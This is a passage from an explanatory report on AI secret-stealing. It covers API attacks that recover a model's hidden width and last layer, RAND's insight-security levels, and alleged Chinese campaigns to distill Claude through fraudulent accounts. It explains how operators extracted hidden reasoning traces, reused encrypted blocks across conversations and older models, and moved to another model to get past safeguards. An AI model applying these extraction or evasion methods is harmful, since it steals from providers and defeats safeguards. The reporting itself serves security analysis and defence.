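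Those company effects include good data and the use of larger models as teachers, so they overstate what a thief could learn from a design document. The study also found a 41-fold difference in efficiency between models from the same company, so a thief might well steal the recipe for one of the less efficient ones. But the general pattern is plausible, and it suggests that stolen methods are more useful to someone who wants a good model cheaply than to a state that wants to overtake the leader without the leader's chips.

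Better measurements of efficiency progress would be useful beyond the study of espionage. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates that knowing the rate would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI research could accelerate itself on a fixed stock of chips. The laboratories presumably know their own rates, which are a valuable secret.

### What a customer could read off the API

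A model's answers can reveal part of its architecture. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that a paying customer could measure a secret model's hidden width, the number of values it uses to represent its state at each point in a text. The companies they tested have since changed their APIs, so the attack is no longer current, but it is a rare case in which outsiders extracted an exact design figure and the owner confirmed it.

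The method relies on the model's last layer. Before it picks a token, the model has condensed the prompt *p* into a list of *h* numbers, the hidden vector **g**(*p*). A fixed table of weights **W**, with one row for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary and *h* columns, turns this list into a score for every token:

**z**(*p*) = **W** **g**(*p*).

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width. In Meta's LLaMA models, for example, the vocabulary size *l* is 32,000 and the hidden width *h* is between 4,096 and 8,192, so at most 8,192 numbers determine all 32,000 scores.

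Now suppose the customer sends *n* prompts and writes the resulting score lists side by side as the columns of a table **Q**. If **H** is the table of the hidden vectors, which the customer never sees, then

**Q** = **W** **H**, so rank(**Q**) ≤ *h*.

The rank is the number of columns that are not combinations of the others. Once the customer has more than *h* score lists, the rank stops growing and almost certainly equals *h*.

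For example, suppose a toy model has four tokens and a hidden width of two, and the rows of **W** are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1).

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Scores (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| C | (5, 5) | (5, 5, 10, 5) |

The scores for C are twice those for A plus those for B. Every new prompt the customer tries will also produce a list that is some mixture of A and B, so the width must be two.

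Real models round their numbers, which blurs the pattern slightly. The researchers therefore computed how much each independent direction contributes to **Q** (its singular values) and looked for the point where the contributions drop sharply. They tested this method on six open models with known widths, and for five of them the estimate was within one of the true width. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

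OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bonus to any token's score. A customer could push four tokens into the top five, compare each with the same reference token and subtract the known bonus. Repeating this for other groups of four filled in the rest of the list. Carlini and colleagues paid very little to measure a model's width this way. A width of 2,048 requires a little over 2,048 prompts and scores for as many tokens on each, or about 4.2 million scores, which is roughly a million queries at four scores each.

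| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The last column refers to **W** itself, which can be recovered from the same scores except for an unknown *h*-by-*h* mixing of its columns. The team recovered **W** this way for two old models with OpenAI's permission and then deleted the data. OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the team not to publish the two for GPT-3.5.

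The researchers warned the affected companies before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Stopping customers from combining the score bonus with log-probabilities is the simplest remedy and makes the attack about ten times more expensive. A company can also add noise to the scores, or add meaningless dimensions to the last layer so that the model looks wider than it is.

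The attack revealed real but limited information. A model's width is a clue to its total size, which might help a rival plan its own model, but it doesn't reveal the training data or the recipe. The team saw no obvious way to reach the deeper layers, because the calculations there are not simple multiplications. Later work has mostly taken other approaches. A 2025 survey by Kaixiang Zhao and colleagues, cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, describes attacks that use queries to extract architectural details and parameters from machine-learning services more generally, and to imitate what a model does. For a large language model, imitation is by far the most practical of these, and a customer can train a model on another model's answers without doing any algebra.

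### When the news is enough

Finlayson and colleagues discovered the same flaw at about the same time as Carlini's team, and nobody suspects either team of stealing from the other. Researchers who read the same papers and use the same products often have the same idea, so claims that a rival's progress must come from theft are always hard to support.

Reasoning models are the most important recent example. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. OpenAI hid the raw trace and did not publish detailed training instructions, but it said that it had trained the model by reinforcement learning (further training on scored attempts) and that results improved when the model had more time to think. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, with a paper on its training method, which rewards a model for correct answers to problems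 that a program can check.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the concept of reasoning models as their example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. Anyone who used o1 could see that the approach worked, which may be the most expensive thing to find out in research.

Suppose a laboratory has ten promising research directions, only one of which works, and each takes three months to test. If it tests them in random order, finding the one that works takes 5.5 tests on average, or sixteen and a half months. If a competitor's product reveals which one works, the laboratory needs only three months. It still has to do the engineering, but it saves more than a year without copying any documents. Security measures can't prevent this as long as the competitor sells the product.

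Epoch AI finds DeepSeek's speed unsurprising for a related reason. If efficiency improves severalfold each year, a follower can come close to a recent model within months on less compute, especially if it also learns from the leader's outputs. OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek concerned outputs, which is different from stealing training methods. There is no public evidence that anyone at DeepSeek had OpenAI's training methods.

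Better evidence could distinguish copying from rediscovery. Independent work leaves a record of dated experiments, most of them failures, while a team that was given the answer tends to reach it without those failures. Two teams that solve the same problem separately will also usually differ in arbitrary details, such as the exact value of a setting that would have worked as well slightly higher. If those details match, copying becomes much more likely, especially if the teams share a harmless mistake. But the accused company holds this evidence. A court can order an American firm to hand it over, but is unlikely to get it from a laboratory in Hangzhou.

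Publication also weakens a claim of theft. Once DeepSeek had published its method, every other laboratory had a lawful source for it, and a thief who took OpenAI's version the following week would have gained only the parts that differed from DeepSeek's.

### RAND's study of how to guard an idea

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to work out what protecting such knowledge would take. They held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, which ten experts attended and ten more contributed to in writing, and interviewed eight experts individually. The participants judged which attacks were feasible for each grade of attacker and which defences would help. The team then compared the two sets of answers to find levels at which the proposed defence was too weak or too strong.

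How hard an insight is to guard depends on its size, how many employees need it for their work, whether it exists as code, documents or memory, and whether outsiders can detect it from the product. Size matters because one person can memorise a short idea but not a training system of tens of thousands of lines.

The study found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. The size of the file makes model weights harder to steal, but a training technique worth hundreds of millions of dollars may take only a few words to write down.

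Of the 44 attack techniques, 38 come from RAND's earlier work on weights. The six new ones reflect the fact that people can see, hear and remember an idea:

- watching or listening from outside a building
- planting a camera or microphone inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- drawing secrets out of an employee in conversation
- learning them from former employees
- corrupting a model's training data so that it later passes on secrets when a trigger appears

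Older spying techniques also matter more when the target is know-how rather than weights, because a hidden microphone can record a research meeting but can't copy a terabyte of weights. The study describes the carved wooden seal that the Soviet Union gave to the American embassy in Moscow in 1945, which contained a listening device that went undiscovered until 1952. It also cites researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who recovered speech from silent high-speed video of everyday objects, such as a bag of crisps, as sound made them vibrate.

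Most leaks would not require such elaborate methods. The experts thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, wrongly configured systems, former employees and compromised open-source software. They worried most about human contact, including employees who give something away at a conference without noticing. AI coding assistants add a new problem, because an assistant that can read all of a company's code may suggest one team's secret technique to a member of another team who has no permission to see it.

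RAND's main answer is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the knowledge their work requires. Its five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) correspond to the same five grades of attacker as the levels for weights, and each assumes suitable protection for the weights. The study illustrates the levels with an invented company, where one team has found a training recipe that saves a great deal of compute. Dr Chen, on another team, needs to know how the recipe responds to different mixtures of training data.

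| Level | Attacker it should stop | How Dr Chen gets her answer | What a thief who takes over her account gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody in particular | A colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read | The recipe |
| ISL1 | Amateurs | She opens the other team's files herself, on properly secured systems | The recipe, and any other team's files |
| ISL2 | Professional opportunists | Her manager asks, and the other team's head sends a summary | Her own team's files and the summary |
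| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A cleared colleague writes a summary without the techniques, and a monitored channel logs the transfer | The cleaned summary; requests to many teams set off an alarm |
| ISL4 | Ordinary operations of leading state services | Two people approve, and her copy carries a mark that identifies her | The cleaned summary; separate encryption keys protect the rest |
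| ISL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | Two people carry the summary on a drive between isolated buildings | The cleaned summary; no network leads to the other team |

Under ISL5, Dr Chen does not even know who works on the recipe. A spy service would have to recruit a separate source in each compartment, so stealing the recipe gets harder as the number of compartments grows.

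Some of these measures would have made Ding's method in the Google case much harder. He evaded the upload monitor by pasting text into a notes app. ISL3 includes controls on copying and pasting, and software that monitors each employee for unusual behaviour. At ISL4, the operating system marks anything derived from a secret file and blocks attempts to write it to an unapproved location.

The levels rest on the judgement of a small group. RAND lists four participants from security engineering, four from security leadership and three who specialise in attacks through people, but only one from AI research. AI researchers, who would have to work under the rules and know best how ideas move through a laboratory, were barely represented. The study is probably better on what an attacker can do than on the burden of a defence, which it doesn't try to measure in money or in lost research.

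### Secrecy and its price

The case for locking down laboratories begins with the risk that stolen methods could substitute for chips, which would make export controls on chips much less effective at preserving a lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who warned OpenAI's board after the 2023 breach, made this argument in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He held that algorithmic secrets were in more immediate danger than weights, and that failing to protect them was the most likely way for China to stay competitive.

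Security also slows the defender. If new security measures cut a laboratory's research speed by a fifth, it loses 2.4 months of progress every year. To preserve its lead, the laboratory must use those measures to keep more than 2.4 months' worth of methods a year from a rival, counting only methods the rival would not have discovered itself or read in a published paper. It is easy to believe that a company that leaks freely to a capable competitor would achieve this, but if rivals already rediscover most of a company's ideas within months, the same measures could shrink its lead.

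Compartments are particularly awkward in AI because improvements affect one another. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had tested separately, the total gain was 7.9 times, not the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the individual gains. A team that can't see other teams' work will misjudge its own results in the same way, and may spend months on a technique that adds almost nothing to what another compartment already has.

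The burden on staff grows quickly above ISL3. At ISL4, employees may work remotely only from approved fixed locations, must report certain relationships and follow strict rules on foreign travel, and the company reviews what they publish and post. ISL5 rules out remote work on secret methods, requires clearance or an equivalent check, and adds on-site living quarters. American laboratories recruit worldwide, and government-style vetting would exclude some of their best people and put off others. Some of these people would take their skills and knowledge to a competitor, perhaps a foreign one.

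At RAND's workshop, experts with an intelligence background mostly considered shielded rooms and soundproofing essential against states, while some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that people who wanted strong security and people who stressed its costs rarely denied either the threat or the costs. They disagreed about whether the secrets justified those costs, and the study deliberately leaves that decision to each company.

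Secrecy also deprives a laboratory of outside criticism. OpenAI and Google both sold access to models whose last layer an outsider could copy, and they learned of the flaw from outside researchers. Carlini and colleagues defend publication by arguing that malicious users would probably have found such a simple flaw anyway. Outsiders have fewer chances to find mistakes in a secret training method. Secrecy also harms the public, because regulators and independent safety researchers can hardly assess a method that most of the company's own staff may not know.

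Supporters of open exchange argue more broadly that the field advanced through publication. After DeepSeek's success, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the company had built on other people's open work and that everyone could now benefit from its own. The history supports him up to a point. Both of the large gains in Gundlach's reconstruction spread through papers, and the laboratories that published them used other people's ideas in return. But openness worked so well partly because the companies involved were not yet spending billions on each generation of models. A leader that publishes everything today pays for research that its rivals get free, and a government that sees those rivals as a military threat will care little that the field as a whole advances faster.

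Keeping methods secret would delay rivals but would not preserve a lead for ever. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with small budgets catch up with the frontier, allows that secret innovations could slow them considerably, but its model still has them catching up in the long run as long as some progress remains public. The length of the delay depends on the insight. An idea that a product reveals on the day of its release does not justify an isolated building that takes years to construct. A long recipe, with hundreds of settings and a record of what failed, is a much better candidate for such protection, because nobody can convey it in casual conversation and a rival would need a lot of compute to reconstruct it.

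ISL1 and ISL2 impose so little burden that even supporters of openness have no good reason to oppose them, and sharing summaries instead of full recipes would have reduced what an intruder could read in OpenAI's forum in 2023. ISL3 looks justified for the few recipes that give a company most of its lead. Before adopting anything higher, a company should be able to say which secret it is protecting and how many months it is likely to stay secret.

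Even at the strictest level, a laboratory has to let people resign. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are based, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, and federal trade secret law does not block a move merely because of what someone knows. A company can remind departing employees of their duty of confidence, and compartments limit how much each of them can take. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that researchers may not recognise which parts of their knowledge belong to the old employer. If one of them steers a new team away from an experiment that failed at the old company, outsiders cannot tell whether the reason was a trade secret or good judgement.

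## Distillation: the campaigns against Anthropic's Claude

In 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of distilling Claude by collecting its answers, mostly through fraudulent accounts, to train their own models. It published detailed figures but little of the evidence behind them. Outsiders can check whether the figures make sense, but mostly have to trust Anthropic about who controlled the accounts.

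### How one model learns from another

Distillation began as a way to shrink a model by training a small "student" to match the probabilities that a large "teacher" gave to every possible next token. If a sentence began "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 8%, and the student would learn both numbers. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that people now also use the word for training on a model's finished answers and for using a stronger model as a judge. API customers generally can't do the original kind, because they see the chosen tokens but not the full list of probabilities.

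Suppose a company wants its model to get better at repairing software. Its engineers first collect thousands of faulty programs to use as prompts, or have the teacher model invent some, concentrating on the faults their own model handles badly. They then send each program to the teacher and save the repaired version, along with the reasoning trace if they can get one.

Some of the repairs will be wrong. The engineers run each repaired program against its tests, throw out the failures and remove near-duplicates. If a program has no tests, they can ask a strong model to look for errors.

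They now have a set of prompts *x* with good answers *y*. The simplest way to use them is supervised fine-tuning, which is ordinary next-token training with the teacher's answers as the text to predict. Formally, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y₁* … *yₜ₋₁*),

where the sum runs over all the tokens of the answer. A token to which the student gave a probability of 20% adds 1.61 to *L*. Once training has raised that probability to 80%, the same token adds only 0.22.

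The teacher can also serve as a grader. The student writes its own repairs, perhaps eight for each program, and the teacher scores them against a list of criteria. The scores are then used to train the student through reinforcement learning. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that a capable grader matters most for work that is hard to check, such as translating an entire codebase into another programming language.

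### What the student picks up

Imitation works best for a skill that the student model's developers have not yet built up themselves. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that in such cases some quickly collected data can produce massive gains. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that when OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work, those given the exact reasoning traces outperformed those given only summaries.

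Anthropic says that in its own research the benefits of distillation spread to other subjects. A model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even if the harvested exchanges contained little about either. Anthropic gives no figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

Distillation usually copies a model unevenly. A student model can pick up its teacher's tone and layout sooner than the teacher's ability to handle unfamiliar problems, and Lambert notes that training on a particular teacher's answers sometimes makes a student worse. Distillation also can't replace large-scale reinforcement learning, because the student has to generate its own attempts, which takes most of the computing power in such training. A company that distils a rival's model therefore still needs a lot of chips.

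Anthropic warns that the teacher model's safeguards do not carry over to the student. This is plausible, since a million answers about software would contain few refusals to help build a weapon. But a developer could collect refusals in the same way as other answers, so the student's lack of safeguards is partly the developer's choice.

AI companies routinely use distillation lawfully. CNAS notes that Black Forest Labs made smaller versions of its own best image model this way, and OpenAI offers distillation tools to business customers. Microsoft AI (2026) lists self-distillation among the methods behind its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1.

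Anthropic objects to distillation done without its permission. The large providers' terms have long barred customers from using a model's answers to build a competing model. Lambert recalls that American academics and open-model developers worried about these terms in 2022 and 2023, but says no company has taken action against a smaller developer.

### The February disclosure

Anthropic made its first detailed accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the three laboratories allegedly used services that resell access. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those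 of unrelated customers.

MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, nearly four-fifths of the total, and mainly targeted Claude's ability to program and use software tools. Anthropic detected this campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges covered a wider range, including data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

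DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three, accounted for only 150,000 exchanges, less than 1% of the total. It used Claude both as a grader and to write harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably so that its own models could learn to steer conversations away from censored topics. Lambert thought 150,000 examples would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model and that a small team had probably collected them without most of the company knowing.

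### Alibaba and the figures of June and September

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing company that develops the Qwen models, of a larger campaign. In a letter to US senators, Anthropic alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).

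Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 covered seven companies and gave much higher figures.

| Company | Exchanges, February disclosure | Exchanges, September disclosure | Period of the September count | Daily average in that period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
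| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | | |
| SenseTime | Not named | No figure | | |

The totals cover different periods, so they give a poor ranking. DeepSeek is third by total but second by daily average. In July it had more exchanges every five hours than Anthropic had attributed to it in the entire February disclosure.

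The June and September figures for Alibaba both cover 1 May to 5 June, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The June figure averages 640,000 exchanges a day. If that rate held through the 36 shared days, the September total leaves about 128 million exchanges for the remaining 56 days, or 2.3 million a day, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement that traffic peaked at nearly 3 million a day. The campaign could therefore have more than tripled its pace after early June, or Anthropic might have found more of the earlier traffic after it published the June figure. Either way, the best estimate for 22 April to 31 July is about 157 million exchanges.

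The account numbers can't be reconciled from what Anthropic has published. The June letter cited more than 25,000 accounts. In September, Anthropic described a first pool of nearly 5,000, which it banned, and a second pool whose size it did not give. It also said the peak traffic came from over 3,500 accounts. The June number might include every account that ever carried Alibaba's traffic, while the 3,500 covers only the peak. The second pool might also have been very large. Some of the accounts carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi too, so even a complete list would not show how many belonged to Alibaba alone.

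Alibaba used a fixed instruction to make Claude write out its reasoning in the visible answer. According to Anthropic, Alibaba turned the results into training data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and also used Claude to help develop its training infrastructure and work on model architecture. This development work hardly counts as distillation, because Alibaba was using Claude much as any software company would, although Anthropic had forbidden Alibaba to use it.

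### Customers who got Claude instead of Kimi

In September, Moonshot was accused of using Claude to answer some customers who thought they were using a Kimi model. Over ten days, it allegedly passed on almost 300,000 customer requests through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. It also allegedly saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted reasoning traces from them for training.

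This would have given Moonshot's customers answers from a strong model and given Moonshot training examples based on real work, which are hard to invent. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with selected customers who reached its models through programming tools such as Claude Code.

The customers' data went along with their requests. Anthropic describes a user, probably connected to the Chinese army, who uploaded surveillance footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Another user exposed working passwords for a Russian government database. If Anthropic's account is accurate, Moonshot and DeepSeek let an American company see Chinese and Russian security work. That would be odd behavior for an arm of Chinese intelligence, and it suggests that commercial motives counted for more than the state's interests, at least in these cases.

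The other campaigns worked differently. Xiaomi replayed conversations from its own MiMo models through Claude and kept Claude's versions as training data. SenseTime bought transcripts from dealers, who had got them from apps and services that log users' conversations. MiniMax allegedly used a shell company to set up its own resale service, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's.

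Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it already had. Before releasing GLM 5.3, it also tried to distill hacking skills from American models. It tried Claude Fable first, gave up because of that model's safeguards, and switched to another American company's leading model, using the older Claude Opus 4.6 as the grader.

### How much text this was

Anthropic reports the size of the campaigns in exchanges, but training sets are usually measured in tokens. If the prompt and answer in an exchange together average 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, the totals come to billions of tokens. For comparison, Lambert puts the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's open model, at 20 billion tokens.

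| Campaign | Exchanges | Tokens, at 2,000 each | Compared with the Olmo 3 set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February disclosure | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 1.5% |
| Moonshot, February disclosure | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | 34% |
| MiniMax, February disclosure | 13 million | 26 billion | 1.3 times |
| Alibaba, June letter | 28.8 million | 57.6 billion | 2.9 times |
| Alibaba, September disclosure | 151 million | 302 billion | 15 times |

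Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which is reasonable for programming agents that read long files. That would multiply every figure in the third column by 5 to 12.5. On his assumption, the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges in the February disclosure alone contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

The amount of usable training text was probably much smaller. A programming agent may need fifty exchanges to finish one task, and each may repeat most of the text before it. Graders' marks, cleaned-up versions of existing text, and answers that went straight to a customer without being saved also count as exchanges. If Alibaba kept a tenth of the 302 billion tokens, it would have had 30 billion, still more than the entire Olmo 3 set.

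Even the full 302 billion tokens are only about 2% of the 15.5 trillion Moonshot used to train Kimi K2. Claude's answers could make up a large part of a model's post-training data but could not replace the text from which it first learned language and facts.

### Who controlled the accounts

Anthropic can count the exchanges on its own servers, but it needs other evidence to connect an account to a laboratory. In February it listed matching IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure, and reports from other companies that had seen the same users. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. It expressed "high confidence" in its attributions in both February and September.

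Anthropic normally cannot see how exchanges with Claude are used to train a finished model. It may have had unusual access here because some of the companies used Claude to build the systems in question. SenseTime, for example, had Claude write its distillation pipeline and monitor training runs. Code that passes through Claude could show what the data was for, but Anthropic has not published any such code or explained in detail how it knows which Qwen versions were trained on the transcripts.

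Outsiders can check very little of this. In the September report, Anthropic published domains and a network address linked to a dating-app fraud so that others could look for them, but gave nothing comparable for the seven laboratories. OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns, and three US agencies made similar accusations that month. Their claims make it more believable that such copying is common, but don't independently confirm that a particular account belonged to Alibaba.

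The claim about Moonshot's customers would be easier to test than the others. An auditor could buy access to Kimi, send it unusual requests and check whether the same requests reached Anthropic's servers. One match would be strong evidence. Moonshot could also give the auditor its routing records.

None of the three laboratories accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published its report. In June, Alibaba did not reply to the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later. Tian said that distillation was common throughout the industry and that the accusation was meant to hold China back. He was right that it is common, but this does not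 answer the charge of fraudulent accounts.

Anthropic competes with all seven companies and supports export controls on chips. In February, it argued that China's rapid progress depended significantly on American models and therefore did not show that the controls had failed. The June letter asked Congress to penalise offenders. Anthropic has reasons to overstate the activity and to describe ordinary use as an attack, but it is the only party with the records. Its exchange counts and its account of resale networks are probably roughly right. Its claims about how much the data helped Chinese models deserve more doubt, because that is where it has the strongest interest and the least direct evidence.

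### Finding the campaigns among ordinary customers

A single request from a distiller often looks harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts. An account's volume alone is a weak sign, because even at its peak Alibaba averaged about 860 exchanges per account per day, which a programmer running several agents could also reach.

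Companies therefore look for combinations of signs. According to Semafor, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that his company uses software and human reviewers to find customers who score the models' answers, try to extract reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. Honest customers do some of these things too. For example, a firm testing its own chatbot may well ask a stronger model to score the replies.

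Even an accurate detector can flag many honest customers when distillers are rare. Suppose a million accounts are honest and 5,000 belong to distillers, and the detector catches 95% of the distillers but wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest accounts. It will flag 4,750 distillers and 5,000 honest customers. Banning them all would be unacceptable, so companies need milder measures. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a critical forum post, explains that when Claude Fable's filter suspects distillation, a weaker model answers instead and the customer is told. The post also says that Anthropic's filters have a history of false alarms.

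Anthropic can also make customers it suspects prove their identity. But *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that gets people in China past such checks, if necessary by finding real people in poor countries to complete the checks. Its customers include students, programmers and hobbyists, and some pay 70 to 90% less than the official price. The resellers can afford this partly because they sell their customers' conversations to model developers. Uren concludes that the conversations are a by-product of a profitable trade that would continue even if the laboratories stopped opening accounts.

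Sharing information would help, because one company may see only part of a campaign that runs across several. Anthropic already shares technical signs of distillation with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. But CNAS notes that contracts can limit such sharing. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the requests go to Amazon, which promises not to share them with the model's developer. Honest businesses pay for that privacy, and many would object if Amazon gave it up to protect Anthropic.

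### Hiding or altering the reasoning trace

Most leading American companies no longer show customers the full reasoning trace. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the extraction of traces one of the most urgent forms of the distillation problem. Claude returns a summary of its reasoning and an encrypted copy of the full trace. The customer's software sends the encrypted copy back with the next message so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.

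This design has a weakness that encryption alone can't remove. The model has to read the trace to use it, so a customer who can't read the block may still be able to get the model to repeat its contents. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly did this by reusing encrypted references outside the conversations they came from. OpenAI found a similar campaign against its own models that began in early July 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says that the operators manipulated the models into reproducing their reasoning, without breaking the encryption.

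In August, a research paper showed that customers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could recover a strong model's encrypted reasoning by passing it to a weaker model from the same company. Mascellino (2026), in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*, reports that OpenAI blocked this route but missed another. OpenAI's API can compress a long conversation into an encrypted item so that the work can continue. Researchers at the security firm Xint found that they could pass an item containing one model's reasoning to an older model, which then wrote the reasoning out.

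Xint discovered the flaw in August. OpenAI fixed it on 23 October and paid the firm $6,000, and Xint published its findings three days later. Xint did not train a model on the traces, and there is no public evidence that anyone else used the flaw to do so. But the flaw existed for at least two months while companies were looking for ways to get such traces.

Anthropic now ties each encrypted block to the conversation that produced it. The API returns an error if a customer has changed the instructions, tools or messages that came before the block, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*. The rule covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only accounts created since 31 August 2026 on several other recent models. On some models, a block also works only in the account that created it or a linked account, so a distiller can't move saved conversations to a new account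 after a ban.

Many honest developers have to adapt because they shorten old messages or change an agent's tools during a task, which now breaks the link. They can drop the affected blocks, but the model then loses its earlier reasoning and may use significantly more tokens, which the customer pays for. Anthropic offers replacement features for the most common cases and says that unchanged conversations are also cheaper to process.

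O'Shei objects more fundamentally that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it. When an agent works alone for hours, the first sign that something has gone wrong is often in its trace. A summary may leave out the step at which the agent stopped following instructions.

A company could instead show a trace but alter it so that a student model learns less from it. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues, 2026) studies how to do this without making the change easy to detect. The change has to be subtle because a distiller who notices altered traces can throw them out. That subtlety is also a problem for customers who read the trace to check the model's work, because they would unknowingly rely on text that the company had deliberately made less useful. If the company hid the trace, they would at least know it was missing.

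### Whether the defences work

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence of a fall of around 90 to 99% in the data distillers collected. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the same range for reasoning tokens, as a 10- to 100-fold reduction. Anthropic can measure only the campaigns it recognises, so a distiller who found a new way to hide would make the defences appear more effective than they were.

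The rest could still be useful to a rival. Cutting Alibaba's three-month total of 302 billion tokens by 90 to 99% would have left between 3 and 30 billion. CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that DeepSeek fine-tuned its R1 model on 6.4 billion tokens. A company that chose its prompts well might get enough for a good fine-tuning set, though it would have to give up the wasteful methods used in the summer.

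OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes the company's own measures. In its internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier messages succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, O'Shei reports. This is a large improvement, but distillers can try many times. Anthropic saw one laboratory test more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and then build a larger campaign on the few that worked. At a success rate of 0.2%, a trial of that size would still find about 24 working techniques. OpenAI would then have to detect and block each one before the laboratory could use it at scale.

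## How much Chinese models owe to American ones: DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Counting the answers a Chinese company collected does not show how much they improved its model. The NSA, CISA and FBI make the strongest official claim about this in their joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (8 September 2026), where they call distillation the core of six Chinese companies' AI development. The public evidence supports the weaker claim that distillation probably helped several Chinese models late in their training. Some of the agencies' dates for DeepSeek can't be right, and nobody has publicly measured how much Moonshot's Kimi K3 gained from Claude.

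### The advisory's facts and judgements

The six companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu (Z.ai) and StepFun, a Shanghai company that was not among the seven Anthropic accused. According to the agencies, they have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when an American company blocked one. MiniMax allegedly tried to trick Claude Code into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

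The advisory mixes claims of this kind, which American companies could check against their logs, with judgements that no log could settle.

| Claim | Kind | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
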